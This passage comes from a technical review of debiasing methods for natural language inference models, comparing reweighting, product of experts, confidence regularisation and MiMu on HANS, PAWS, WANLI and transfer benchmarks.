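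Ravichander and colleagues tested reweighting, PoE and confidence regularisation. They measured reliance on a shortcut as the share of predictions that matched the label the shortcut pointed to. A share of 50% means the shortcut had no influence, and 100% means it determined every answer. Reweighting and PoE almost eliminated reliance on the targeted shortcut, lowering the share from 85–99% to 47–50%. The last four columns below give the share for the hidden shortcut, averaged over five runs.

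| Task | Ordinary accuracy without either shortcut | Hidden shortcut: ordinary | Reweighting | PoE | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 94.5% | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Compare sums | 83.0% | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| Divisibility of sums | 49.9% | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 67.6% | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.5% |
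| Logical operators | 100.0% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Common sense | 50.2% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% |

Reweighting and PoE increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, but confidence regularisation produced it in only three tasks. That method also removed less of the targeted shortcut in some tasks. In the common-sense task, 68% of predictions still matched the targeted shortcut, which may have limited the hidden shortcut's influence on the answer.

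BERT relied almost completely on the hidden shortcut in the two tasks it could not learn, divisibility and common sense. The margin model predicts this, because when the real signal is close to zero, even a weak shortcut determines the answer if nothing opposes it. BERT also relied on the hidden shortcut in the logic task, even though it could solve that task. After reweighting, it was right on 99.7% of pairs without shortcuts, but it still followed the hidden shortcut in 90.4% of pairs that contained it.

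Debiasing rarely made BERT better at the tasks themselves. Accuracy on pairs without shortcuts rose by more than one point in only one case, from 67.6% to 70.1% for synonyms and antonyms with PoE. To test whether the hidden shortcut was the cause, Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the targeted shortcut in the data. Accuracy at comparing first numbers then rose from 86.7% to 95.5% with reweighting, but accuracy on the divisibility and common-sense tasks stayed close to chance, as would happen if the model had no way to solve them without a shortcut.

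When Ravichander and colleagues added wrong labels to the synonym task, models debiased with reweighting or PoE relied more on the hidden shortcut. Models trained after deleting all pairs with the targeted shortcut relied on the hidden one most. A larger model, DeBERTa-large, behaved much like BERT on the three language tasks.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that debiasing a language model for one shortcut can shift its answers towards another. They do not show which mechanism causes this shift, because loss of support and growing reliance would both increase the share of predictions that match the hidden shortcut. The planted shortcuts are also simpler than those in MNLI, and the training sets are small (2,080 to 20,000 pairs).

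### MiMu: reducing reliance on unknown shortcuts

Researchers can't target the remaining shortcuts one by one if they don't know what they are. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a method that doesn't need a list of shortcuts. They began with image classifiers trained on pictures whose background, watermark or both matched the label. When these cues became misleading, the classifier trained with background cues did worst, the one trained with watermarks did better, and those trained with both were in between.

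Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the watermark had reduced reliance on the background, the stronger shortcut. Removing only the watermark could then make a model rely more on the background, which would be growing reliance rather than loss of support. However, the experiment only added shortcuts and never removed one from a trained model.

MiMu trains two copies of the same model in turn:

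1. The first copy learns with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, since models that rely on shortcuts tend to be overconfident.
2. The second copy learns from the correct labels and from the first copy's predictions. Training also hides a random 10% to 20% of the positions in its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes. This discourages the model from depending on one fixed region.
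3. Another penalty keeps the attention weights at the remaining positions close to those of the first copy, in case a strong shortcut is among them.
4. A final step adjusts the second copy's probabilities so that they better match how often it is right.

With BERT trained on MNLI, MiMu raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 70.7%. Accuracy rose from 83.4% to 83.8% on MNLI's mismatched set and fell from 84.2% to 83.2% on the matched set. Without the second copy, HANS accuracy was 65.5%, so much of the gain depended on the masking and alignment stage. Among the earlier methods Zhao and colleagues list for comparison, reweighting with overlap features had the highest HANS accuracy, at 69.2%.

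The language results provide little evidence of how methods handle several shortcuts at once, because HANS was the only NLI challenge set and all three of its heuristics concern overlap. The image results are more relevant. When both the background and the watermark were misleading, MiMu raised accuracy from 74.2% to 78.7%, while the best other method gained only 0.3 points.

Zhao and colleagues also tested MiMu on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may or may not be paraphrases. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on non-paraphrases and fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on paraphrases. High overlap had misled the model on non-paraphrases and helped it on paraphrases, so some drop on paraphrases was to be expected if the model relied on overlap less. However, a model that had started to treat overlap as evidence against a paraphrase would show the same pattern.

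## Overcorrection of the targeted shortcut

Debiasing can cause errors by exposing other shortcuts, but also by overcorrecting for the shortcut it targets. For example, a model that discounts word overlap too heavily rejects hypotheses that do follow from their premises.

### What the product of experts converges to

For the product of experts (PoE), a short calculation gives the size of the correction. Let *P_y* be the true probability of label *y* given everything in the pair, *b_y* the bias-only model's probability and *p_y* the main model's. The training loss is lowest when the prediction it scores equals *P*. In PoE, that prediction is the normalised product of *p* and *b*, so with enough data and a flexible enough main model, training ends where

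*p_y* · *b_y* ∝ *P_y*, and therefore *p_y* ∝ *P_y* / *b_y*.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, use this result to work out when a debiased model gives the wrong answer. Suppose that a pair has high overlap and is probably, but not certainly, an entailment:

| Label | True probability *P* | Bias-only *b* | *P* / *b* | Main model *p* |
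|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Contradiction | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.44 |

Multiplying the last column by *b* and rescaling recovers the true probabilities, so the training loss is as low as possible. But at test time the main model is used alone, and it predicts non-entailment for examples where entailment is correct seven times out of ten.

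Reweighting has a similar optimum, *p_y* ∝ *P_y* · (1 − *b_y*), which gives entailment a probability of 0.20 in this example. Debiased Focal Loss with γ = 2 squares the factor (1 − *b_y*), which reduces that probability to 0.03.

Whether an entailment probability of 0.11 is a mistake depends partly on the test data. If the bias-only model is accurate and Clark and colleagues' independence assumption holds, the rest of the sentence pair justifies 0.11, and only the overlap made entailment likely. The model's answer would then suit a dataset in which overlap carries no information, though it would usually be wrong on MNLI. If the bias-only model is overconfident, the answer is harder to defend on either dataset. For example, if overlap justified probabilities of only 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, dividing by those would leave entailment at 0.44, still the most likely label.

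Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the debiased model does not predict the most likely label exactly when the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than *P* does. This also holds for three labels if *P* and the bias-only model each split the remaining probability equally between the other two. In the example, the bias-only model gives the most likely label a probability of 0.90, which is higher than the 0.70 under *P*.

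This error doesn't arise when the label is certain. If *P* is 1 for entailment and 0 for the other labels, dividing by *b* leaves the zeros at zero, and the main model still gives entailment a probability of 1. Many NLI labels are not certain, as disagreements among SNLI's crowd workers show.

Debiased models reject many of the entailed pairs in HANS even though the labels are not in doubt, probably because the models cannot always tell entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. If 70% of the pairs in a group are entailed and BERT cannot tell the pairs apart, its best estimate of the probability of entailment is 0.70 for each, and PoE lowers that estimate for all of them.

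An experiment in *Mind the Trade-off* supports this account. Most of the MNLI accuracy that BERT lost through PoE was on examples that the bias-only model could solve. Recombining the two models at test time restored BERT's original MNLI accuracy, but also its original poor HANS score.

### Calibrating the bias-only model

If overconfidence makes overcorrection worse, a better-calibrated bias-only model should reduce it. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. Xiong and colleagues calibrated the trained bias-only model before training BERT. Their more effective method, a Dirichlet calibrator, applies a learned linear transformation to the logarithms of the bias-only model's probabilities. The scores are averages over five runs.

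| Bias-only model | MNLI: ordinary | PoE | Calibrated PoE | Targeted set | Ordinary | PoE | Calibrated PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap features | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.1 | HANS | 61.2 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| BERT trained on a small sample | 84.2 | 80.7 | 82.3 | HANS | 61.2 | 69.0 | 70.7 |
| Hypothesis only | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.7 | Hard subset (word patterns) | 72.6 | 76.8 | 77.6 |

When the bias-only model used overlap features, calibrating it recovered almost all the MNLI accuracy lost with PoE. The gain on HANS is less certain because PoE's scores there had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs. The hypothesis-only model had been underconfident, so calibration made it more confident and MNLI accuracy fell slightly further, as the theory also predicts. When Xiong and colleagues changed the bias-only model's confidence directly in a separate test, MNLI accuracy rose as confidence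 fell.

### Accuracy on the two halves of HANS

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested three debiasing methods and reported accuracy separately for the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS. Their version of PoE used TinyBERT as the bias-only model. Long tuning trained the model for 20 epochs instead of three. The third method continued training on about 66,000 "forgettable" MNLI pairs, which a bag-of-words model had either never learned or learned and then forgotten.

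They also tested the models on WANLI, a dataset of pairs that GPT-3 generated and crowd workers checked. WANLI appears to contain fewer artefacts than MNLI.

| Model and training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, overall | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 | 56.9 |
| BERT, long tuning | 83.4 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 65.8 | 58.0 |
| BERT, forgettable pairs | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 73.8 | 59.0 |
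| BERT, PoE | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.2 | 98.5 | 48.2 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| RoBERTa, forgettable pairs | 85.6 | 88.1 | 69.7 | 78.9 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa, PoE | 84.6 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 77.0 | 73.4 |

PoE raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs by 32.9 points but lowered it on entailed pairs by 26.9, for an overall gain of only 3.0. The main change was that BERT answered "entailment" for 55% of HANS pairs instead of 85%, and it became only slightly better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs. Training on forgettable pairs raised overall accuracy by 9.9 points and lowered accuracy on entailed pairs by 6.7, so progress on HANS does not require a large loss on entailed pairs.

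These figures do not show that BERT now treats overlap as evidence against entailment. A three-way model with no useful evidence would answer "entailment" about a third of the time, and BERT still did so for more than half of the pairs. Some of the loss may instead occur because BERT no longer gets correct answers from overlap on pairs it can't work out another way. The share was lower in Clark and colleagues' experiment, where a PoE-trained BERT answered "entailment" for 36% of the lexical-overlap pairs, close to the rate expected from guessing.

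On WANLI, by contrast, PoE raised accuracy by about 14 points for both models, even though it lowered accuracy on MNLI. Neither of the other methods gained more than 2.3 points. PoE's gain is one of the largest on an untargeted dataset in the debiasing studies discussed so far, but it's hard to interpret without accuracy for each label, which Rajaee and colleagues don't report. Their analysis merges neutral and contradiction into a single non-entailment label. If they also scored WANLI this way, and most of its pairs are not entailed, a model could gain accuracy just by answering "entailment" less often.

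### Low overlap and the reverse shortcut

HANS contains only pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. To test lower levels of overlap as well, Rajaee and colleagues ran their MNLI-trained models on all of SNLI and grouped the pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise.

| Word overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
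|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| 0% | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The strong bias towards entailment appears only at full overlap. A single new word in the hypothesis can move a pair into the next group, where BERT is right on 83.0% of non-entailed pairs, compared with 13.3% at full overlap. HANS therefore measures a narrower failure than the phrase "word-overlap bias" suggests.

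Below 60% overlap, both models make the opposite error and label too many entailments as non-entailment. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", but the sentences share no words, so a model that treats low overlap as a sign of non-entailment gets the pair wrong.

None of the three debiasing methods corrected this. At full overlap, they improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs but reduced it somewhat on entailed ones. At low overlap, they did about as well as ordinary training, or worse. In principle, PoE should help at both high and low overlap. If the bias-only model gives entailment too low a probability when overlap is low, dividing by that probability raises the main model's probability of entailment. TinyBERT's predictions may not have been confident enough for this to matter.

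The low scores may reflect difficulty as well as bias. Recognising an entailment with no shared words requires knowledge of word meaning, such as that people sitting in grass are usually outdoors. SNLI also has some wrong labels, which Rajaee and colleagues say are especially common in its rarer groups.

Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT on a fill-in-the-blank version of HANS before any NLI training, and its accuracy was similar on entailed (57.5%) and non-entailed pairs (53.1%). After fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, it answered "entailment" almost every time, so the overlap bias seems to arise in fine-tuning. They also removed all 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the forgettable set. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS fell only from 55.9% to 50.3%, far above the 29.3% it reached with ordinary training. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on training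 pairs that resemble HANS.

### The breakdown in UNMASK

PoE did much less damage to entailed pairs in *UNMASK*. Ravuru and Srivastava state that accuracy on these pairs stayed above 97% for every method except LEACE. They list accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for each of the three heuristics and the overall score, but give entailed accuracy only for LEACE. Because all the parts of HANS are the same size, the missing figure follows from the others:

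entailed accuracy = 2 × overall accuracy − mean of the three non-entailed accuracies.

For BERT with PoE, accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 54.3% for lexical overlap, 15.3% for subsequences and 29.0% for constituents, averaging 32.9%. The overall score was 63.8%, so accuracy on entailed pairs must have been about 94.8%.

| Training | BERT: non-entailed | BERT: entailed (implied) | RoBERTa: non-entailed | RoBERTa: entailed (implied) |
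|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4 | 99.4 | 50.5 | 98.5 |
| PoE | 32.9 | 94.8 | 58.9 | 97.1 |
| PoE with group weights | 36.5 | 93.5 | 61.7 | 95.4 |
| DFR, whole model | 16.3 | 97.3 | 55.9 | 97.6 |
| SCER | 21.3 | 97.9 | 51.9 | 98.7 |
| JTT | 31.2 | 85.2 | 50.6 | 94.3 |

The 97% claim holds for DFR and SCER. It fails for PoE on BERT, and for JTT and PoE with group weights on both models. The largest exception is JTT on BERT, which lost 14 points on entailed pairs.

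The implied figures are approximate. For LEACE, the same calculation gives 74.6% with BERT and 70.7% with RoBERTa, whereas Ravuru and Srivastava report 72.2% and 59.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap of nearly 12 points for RoBERTa, so at least one of the published numbers is probably wrong. Even so, BERT appears to have lost about 5 points on entailed pairs with PoE in this study, compared with 27 in Rajaee and colleagues' experiment.

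### Whether the bias-only model explains the difference

The two BERT baselines started with different scores, so their losses are hard to compare. The RoBERTa results are easier to compare because, after ordinary training, the model scored 98.5% on entailed pairs in both studies, and 48.2% and 50.5% on non-entailed pairs. With TinyBERT as the bias-only model, PoE raised the score on non-entailed pairs by 23.2 points and lowered the score on entailed pairs by 19.2. In *UNMASK*, where the bias-only model saw only surface patterns, PoE raised the non-entailed score by 8.4 points and lowered the entailed score by 1.4. The overall scores were almost the same, at 77.0% and 78.0%.

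A difference in the bias-only models' confidence could produce this result. The three overlap patterns in *UNMASK* match pairs that share more than two words, pairs whose shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence, and pairs whose shared words exceed 40% of all the distinct words in the pair. Of the pairs matching each pattern, 39%, 54% and 56% respectively are entailed. None of the patterns singles out pairs with complete overlap, 89% of which are entailed in MNLI, according to McCoy and colleagues' counts.

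A bias-only model limited to such patterns is less likely to be very confident about HANS pairs. If it gave entailment a probability of 0.56 in the earlier example and split the rest equally, the main model would learn to give entailment a probability of 0.48, which would still make it the most likely label. TinyBERT reads both sentences and can be much more confident. Like the bag-of-words model that He and colleagues used, it may also capture more than the bias.

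The comparison by Xiong and colleagues fits this explanation, since PoE lowered MNLI scores by 3.5 points with the weakly trained BERT and by 1.4 with overlap features, while HANS scores were similar. But explicit features don't guarantee a mild correction. Clark and colleagues used them and still saw a large loss on entailed lexical-overlap pairs. One of their features marked complete overlap, so their bias-only model could be most confident on the kind of pair that HANS contains. The size of the bias-only model may matter less than what it can detect and how confident it is.

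This is an inference from separate experiments. Ravuru and Srivastava also list a setting for the weight of the PoE loss, which may have made their version milder. Isolating the effect would require training the same main model with each bias-only model, keeping everything else fixed, and reporting results on both halves of HANS.

For hypothesis cues, Mathew reports how often the main model agrees with the bias-only model, which helps to show whether a correction has gone too far. The bias-only model was right on 45.8% of SNLI pairs, so a perfect main model would agree with it on 45.8%. Agreement was 49.9% after ordinary training and 45.0% after debiasing, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The correction was therefore close to the right size. However, Mathew's training formula differs from standard PoE, and the bias-only model was much weaker than the hypothesis-only classifiers in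 other studies.

*Guide the Learner* (2023) points out that an adjustment based only on the bias-only model's answer can suppress helpful, unbiased examples. As another possible remedy, it proposes also comparing attribution scores, which estimate how much each word contributed to a model's prediction. These scores can help identify when two models give the same answer for different reasons.

### Confidence regularisation

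*Mind the Trade-off* introduced confidence regularisation to avoid the loss of in-distribution accuracy. It uses the bias-only model to make the main model less confident on biased examples, without pushing it towards another label. The training has three steps:

1. A copy of BERT, the teacher, trains on MNLI in the ordinary way and gives each training pair the label probabilities *t*.
2. The method softens these probabilities according to β, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

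   *s_j* = *t_j*^(1 − β) / Σ_k *t_k*^(1 − β).

3. A new copy of BERT, the main model, learns to match *s* by minimising −Σ_j *s_j* · log *p_j*.

When β is 0, the targets equal the teacher's probabilities. As β approaches 1, each label's target approaches one third. If the teacher gives entailment 0.70 and the other two labels 0.15 each, and β is 0.90, the targets are 0.37, 0.32 and 0.32. Entailment still has the highest target, because raising probabilities to the same positive power never changes their order. PoE, by contrast, reduced entailment to 0.11 in the earlier example.

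This protection can also preserve the teacher's mistakes. The main model learns from the teacher's predictions, and the correct label affects its targets only through β. If the teacher confidently predicts "entailment" for a non-entailed pair with high overlap, β is low and the target keeps the wrong prediction almost unchanged.

Confidence regularisation raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1%, about the same as PoE (69.2%). It left accuracy on the matched MNLI development set at 84.3% and raised accuracy on the matched test set by 0.1 points, whereas PoE lowered test accuracy by 1.6 points. Part of the HANS gain came from training on a teacher's probabilities, since doing so without softening them raised accuracy to 64.4%.

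When used against hypothesis cues, confidence regularisation kept more of BERT's MNLI accuracy than PoE did but helped less on the hard subset. It raised the score on the matched hard subset from 76.8% to 78.3%, while PoE raised it to 79.8%.

*Mind the Trade-off* doesn't report separate scores for the two halves of HANS, so we can't tell whether the method reduced accuracy on the entailed pairs. It does report separate scores for the two labels in PAWS, the paraphrase set on which Zhao and colleagues tested MiMu. The models in this experiment were trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to recognise duplicate questions.

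| Training on QQP | PAWS, paraphrases | PAWS, non-paraphrases | QQP, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 9.8 | 88.4 |
| PoE | 71.0 | 49.9 | 80.8 |
| Learned-Mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 | 77.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 91.0 | 19.8 | 85.0 |

Confidence regularisation lost 5.9 points on paraphrases, compared with 25.9 for PoE, but gained only 10.0 on non-paraphrases, compared with 40.1. It therefore avoided most of the overcorrection but left most of the original bias in place.

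The training data may explain why the method did less well here than on HANS. Overlap features alone were enough to classify almost 80% of the QQP training pairs correctly, and the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of them. In MNLI, the same kind of model did so for only 12% of pairs. Many of the softened QQP targets were therefore close to uniform and gave BERT little to learn from. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining PAWS pairs to 77.1% with confidence regularisation and 71.6% with ordinary training.

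## Transfer to other NLI datasets and domains

A shortcut that fails on a challenge set may still work in an ordinary NLI dataset, or it may be uninformative there or favor the wrong label. Whether debiasing improves transfer therefore depends partly on the target dataset.

### Shared and reversed shortcuts

Suppose a task has two labels, and a model can label 60% of the sentence pairs correctly from their meaning. On the other 40%, an ordinary model follows a cue, while a debiased model guesses and is right half the time. The cue gives the right label 70% of the time in dataset A and 40% of the time in dataset B.

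| Dataset | Ordinary model | Debiased model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cue right 70% of the time) | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88% | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80% | −8 points |
| B (cue right 40% of the time) | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 76% | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 80% | +4 points |

More generally, if the model can work out a share *s* of the pairs, the cue is right with probability *r*, and a guess is right with probability *g*, then

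change in accuracy = (1 − *s*) · (*g* − *r*).

Debiasing helps if the cue is less accurate than guessing and hurts if it is more accurate. With three equally common labels, a guess is right only a third of the time, so the cue in dataset B would be more accurate than guessing, and removing it would lower the score by 2.7 points. Debiasing affects a stronger model less. At *s* = 0.90, the two changes in the table shrink to −2 and +1.

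Debiasing can also change *s*. If it makes the model learn more about how the sentences relate, *s* might rise to 0.70. Accuracy would then be 85% on both datasets, a loss of 3 points on A and a gain of 9 on B. If debiasing discards useful evidence and *s* falls to 0.50, accuracy would be 75% on both, lower than with ordinary training.

### Testing whether a shortcut carries over

Researchers test whether two datasets share hypothesis cues by training a hypothesis-only classifier on one and testing it on the other. Belinkov and colleagues trained one on SNLI. It did about 10 points better than always choosing the most frequent label on MNLI, but worse on every other dataset they tried. They concluded that those other datasets contain different cues or none.

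That comparison depends on label frequencies as well as cues. SNLI's labels are equally common, so a classifier trained on it may do badly on a dataset with one dominant label even if its cues still work there. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by measuring AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random pair with a given label above a random pair without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the cues don't help predict the label, and a lower value means they mislead the classifier.

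They then debiased DIIN, a neural model that compares the premise and hypothesis word by word, by weighting each training pair by 1 / P(y | h), where P(y | h) is BERT's estimate of the probability of the pair's label given only its hypothesis. A label with probability P given a hypothesis contributes P × 1/P = 1 after weighting, so all labels become equally common for every hypothesis.

These weights can be very large. A label with a probability of 0.02 has a weight of 50, and a small error in the estimated probability changes the weight a lot. Zhang and colleagues therefore used 1 / [(1 − ε) · P(y | h) + ε], which lowers that weight to about 34 when ε is 0.01 and to 8.5 when ε is 0.1. In the table, "near-complete" removal means an ε of 0.01 for SNLI and 0.02 for MNLI, and "partial" removal means an ε of 0.1. At the near-complete values, a hypothesis-only model trained with the same weights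 had an AUC close to 0.5 on all the test sets.

| Training set | Test set | AUC of cues | Ordinary accuracy | Partial removal | Near-complete removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 0.850 | 87.0 | 83.6 | 78.9 |
| SNLI | MNLI mismatched | 0.640 | 64.0 | 60.4 | 56.0 |
| SNLI | SICK | 0.625 | 52.1 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| SNLI | JOCI | 0.508 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 46.2 |
| MNLI | MNLI mismatched | 0.725 | 76.4 | 72.8 | 68.2 |
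| MNLI | SNLI | 0.648 | 68.5 | 64.2 | 61.4 |
| MNLI | SICK | 0.608 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 57.2 |
| MNLI | JOCI | 0.459 | 41.2 | 48.8 | 48.6 |

Most of these results fit the shared-shortcut account. The largest gain, 7.6 points, came on JOCI after training on MNLI, the only case in which the cues were misleading. JOCI tests common-sense inference, and its hypotheses were not written by crowd workers to match a label. Accuracy fell in both directions between SNLI and MNLI, which share cues.

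SICK is the exception. Its AUC shows that the cues are useful there, yet accuracy rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that debiasing made DIIN learn more about meaning, which corresponds to a higher *s* in the example. Debiasing may also have changed how often the model chose each label, in a way that happened to suit SICK.

Partial removal gave higher accuracy than near-complete removal in all eight rows, even where the cues were misleading. Extreme weights make training depend on a few pairs, some of which are probably hard to predict from the hypothesis because they are mislabeled.

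### Gains and losses after training on SNLI

Four other studies trained models on SNLI and tested them on a wider range of datasets. Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent against one adversary, and Stacey and colleagues trained it against 20. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT with a hypothesis-only model, using either PoE or Debiased Focal Loss (DFL). *Learning from others' mistakes* used PoE with TinyBERT as the bias-only model. The table gives the change in points from ordinary training.

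| Test set | InferSent, one adversary | InferSent, 20 adversaries | BERT, PoE | BERT, DFL | BERT, PoE with TinyBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR (semantic roles) | +6.5 | +13.5 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +4.6 |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | +1.6 | +12.2 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| DPR (pronouns) | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| SciTail (science) | −0.5 | +0.5 | +3.8 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| Add-one (added adjectives) | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.3 |
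| JOCI (common sense) | +0.2 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.1 | – |
| MPE (several premises) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.7 | – |
| SICK | +1.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.9 | – |
| GLUE diagnostic set | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | −6.1 |
| MNLI matched | +1.4 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | – |
| MNLI mismatched | +1.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | – |
| SNLI hard subset | −1.8 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.5 | −3.1 |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested on Quora Question Pairs, treating duplicate questions as entailment, where PoE gained 0.8 points and DFL 1.5.

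Gains clearly outnumber losses, but most are small, and a few datasets dominate the averages. Stacey and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points over these 12 datasets and SNLI itself, but only 0.6 points when SPR and FN+ are excluded. Both datasets have two labels, and the ordinary model scored 30.4% on SPR and 38.4% on FN+, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Debiasing raised these scores to about 44% and 51%, so it removed some systematic errors, but there is little sign that the model learned to solve the tasks. DPR is similarly uninformative, since every model in the BERT studies scored about 50% on it.

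The result on the SNLI hard subset is more reliable. Stacey and colleagues trained ten models of each kind, and those with 20 adversaries scored an average of 1.6 points higher than the ordinary ones (p = 0.015). With one adversary, the gain was 1.1 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

MNLI's cues resemble SNLI's, so under the shared-shortcut account, debiasing on SNLI should not help on MNLI. Debiased BERT lost up to 0.8 points on MNLI and gained on every other dataset that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested, but adversarial training led to gains of 1.4 and 1.7 points on MNLI's two halves. When Belinkov and colleagues made the adversary stronger, those gains shrank to 0.3 and 0.6, while the gain on FN+ grew from 1.6 to 5.4 and a small loss on SciTail became a gain of 2.7. The stronger adversary also caused losses of 2.2 points on JOCI, 0.5 on DPR and 4.2 on the SNLI hard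 subset.

The stronger adversary's largest gain was on SICK, where accuracy rose from 25.6% to 36.6%. An unusually weak baseline explains much of that gain. The baseline scored 54.1% on SICK after Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues corrected several errors in the InferSent code and the data processing, and made the sentence vectors smaller. They also reran the adversarial method and reported losses on eight of 12 datasets, but they give exactly the same scores for a second method by Belinkov and colleagues, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong.

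With this corrected InferSent, PoE improved accuracy by an average of 1.7 points over the 12 datasets, about twice its average gain for BERT. The formula predicts a larger effect on a weaker model. However, nearly half of InferSent's total gain came from SPR, where accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.5%, about what guessing would achieve. PoE reduced accuracy by 1.1 points on SciTail and 0.4 on MNLI matched, while DFL reduced it by 1.9 on the GLUE diagnostic set and 0.3 on MNLI matched.

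*Learning from others' mistakes* describes its transfer results as equal to or better than earlier ones, except on the GLUE diagnostic set and the SNLI hard subset. Adding the ordinary loss to the PoE loss reduced the drop on the diagnostic set from 6.1 points to 2.1, turned the drops on the hard subset and Add-one into gains of 0.8 and 0.5, and kept 3.9 of the 4.4 points gained on SciTail. The drops probably arose because TinyBERT captures valid evidence as well as shortcuts. Such evidence is likely to matter on the diagnostic set, which tests specific points of grammar and meaning.

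Some of the benefit of debiasing remains when the model is fine-tuned on data from the new dataset. Belinkov and colleagues fine-tuned SNLI-trained models on increasing amounts of MNLI or SICK data. Debiasing beforehand made little difference on MNLI, but it helped on SICK with most amounts of data, most clearly when there was very little.

### A benchmark of 14 datasets

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, compared several debiasing methods. They applied each method to the same simple recurrent model, trained on SNLI, and averaged accuracy over 14 other datasets. "Weighting" is the 1 / P(y | h) method from their 2019 paper.

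| Model | SNLI | Average of 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, ordinary training | 79.6 | 49.4 |
| With an adversary | 78.4 | 50.5 |
| With weighting | 75.4 | 49.9 |
| With PoE | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| With Learned-Mixin | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| With Learned-Mixin +H | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Most frequent label | 32.8 | 47.1 |
| Hypothesis-only classifier | 66.9 | 45.8 |
| Random forest with 19 features | 54.0 | 53.2 |
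| BERT, ordinary training | 90.6 | 62.2 |

All five methods raised average accuracy on other datasets and lowered accuracy on SNLI, but the loss on SNLI varied greatly. The adversary gained 1.1 points on average and lost 1.2 on SNLI, whereas Learned-Mixin gained 1.7 and lost 23.2. An average can also mask losses on individual datasets, as the results for SNLI-trained models show.

PoE had the largest gain, 3.3 points, but the debiased model still did slightly worse than a random forest using handcrafted features, a much simpler classifier. Replacing the recurrent model with an ordinary BERT raised the average by 12.8 points, so the choice of base model mattered far more for transfer than the choice of debiasing method.

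### Settings chosen on the target dataset

Studies of SNLI-trained models generally chose the settings that control the strength of debiasing separately for each test dataset. Belinkov and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings, picked the one that did best on a dataset's development set, and reported its test accuracy. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried seven values for BERT. They argue that the right amount of debiasing depends on how far the target dataset shares SNLI's cues. They used their default settings when testing on the SNLI hard subset.

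This procedure keeps the test items separate from the items used for selection, but it still overstates transfer in three ways:

- It requires labelled data from the target, which a researcher moving to a new domain may not have.
- It produces a different model for each dataset, so no single model need achieve all the reported gains.
- It gives debiasing many attempts and ordinary training only one. Weak settings also make most of these methods nearly identical to ordinary training, which limits how much they can lose.

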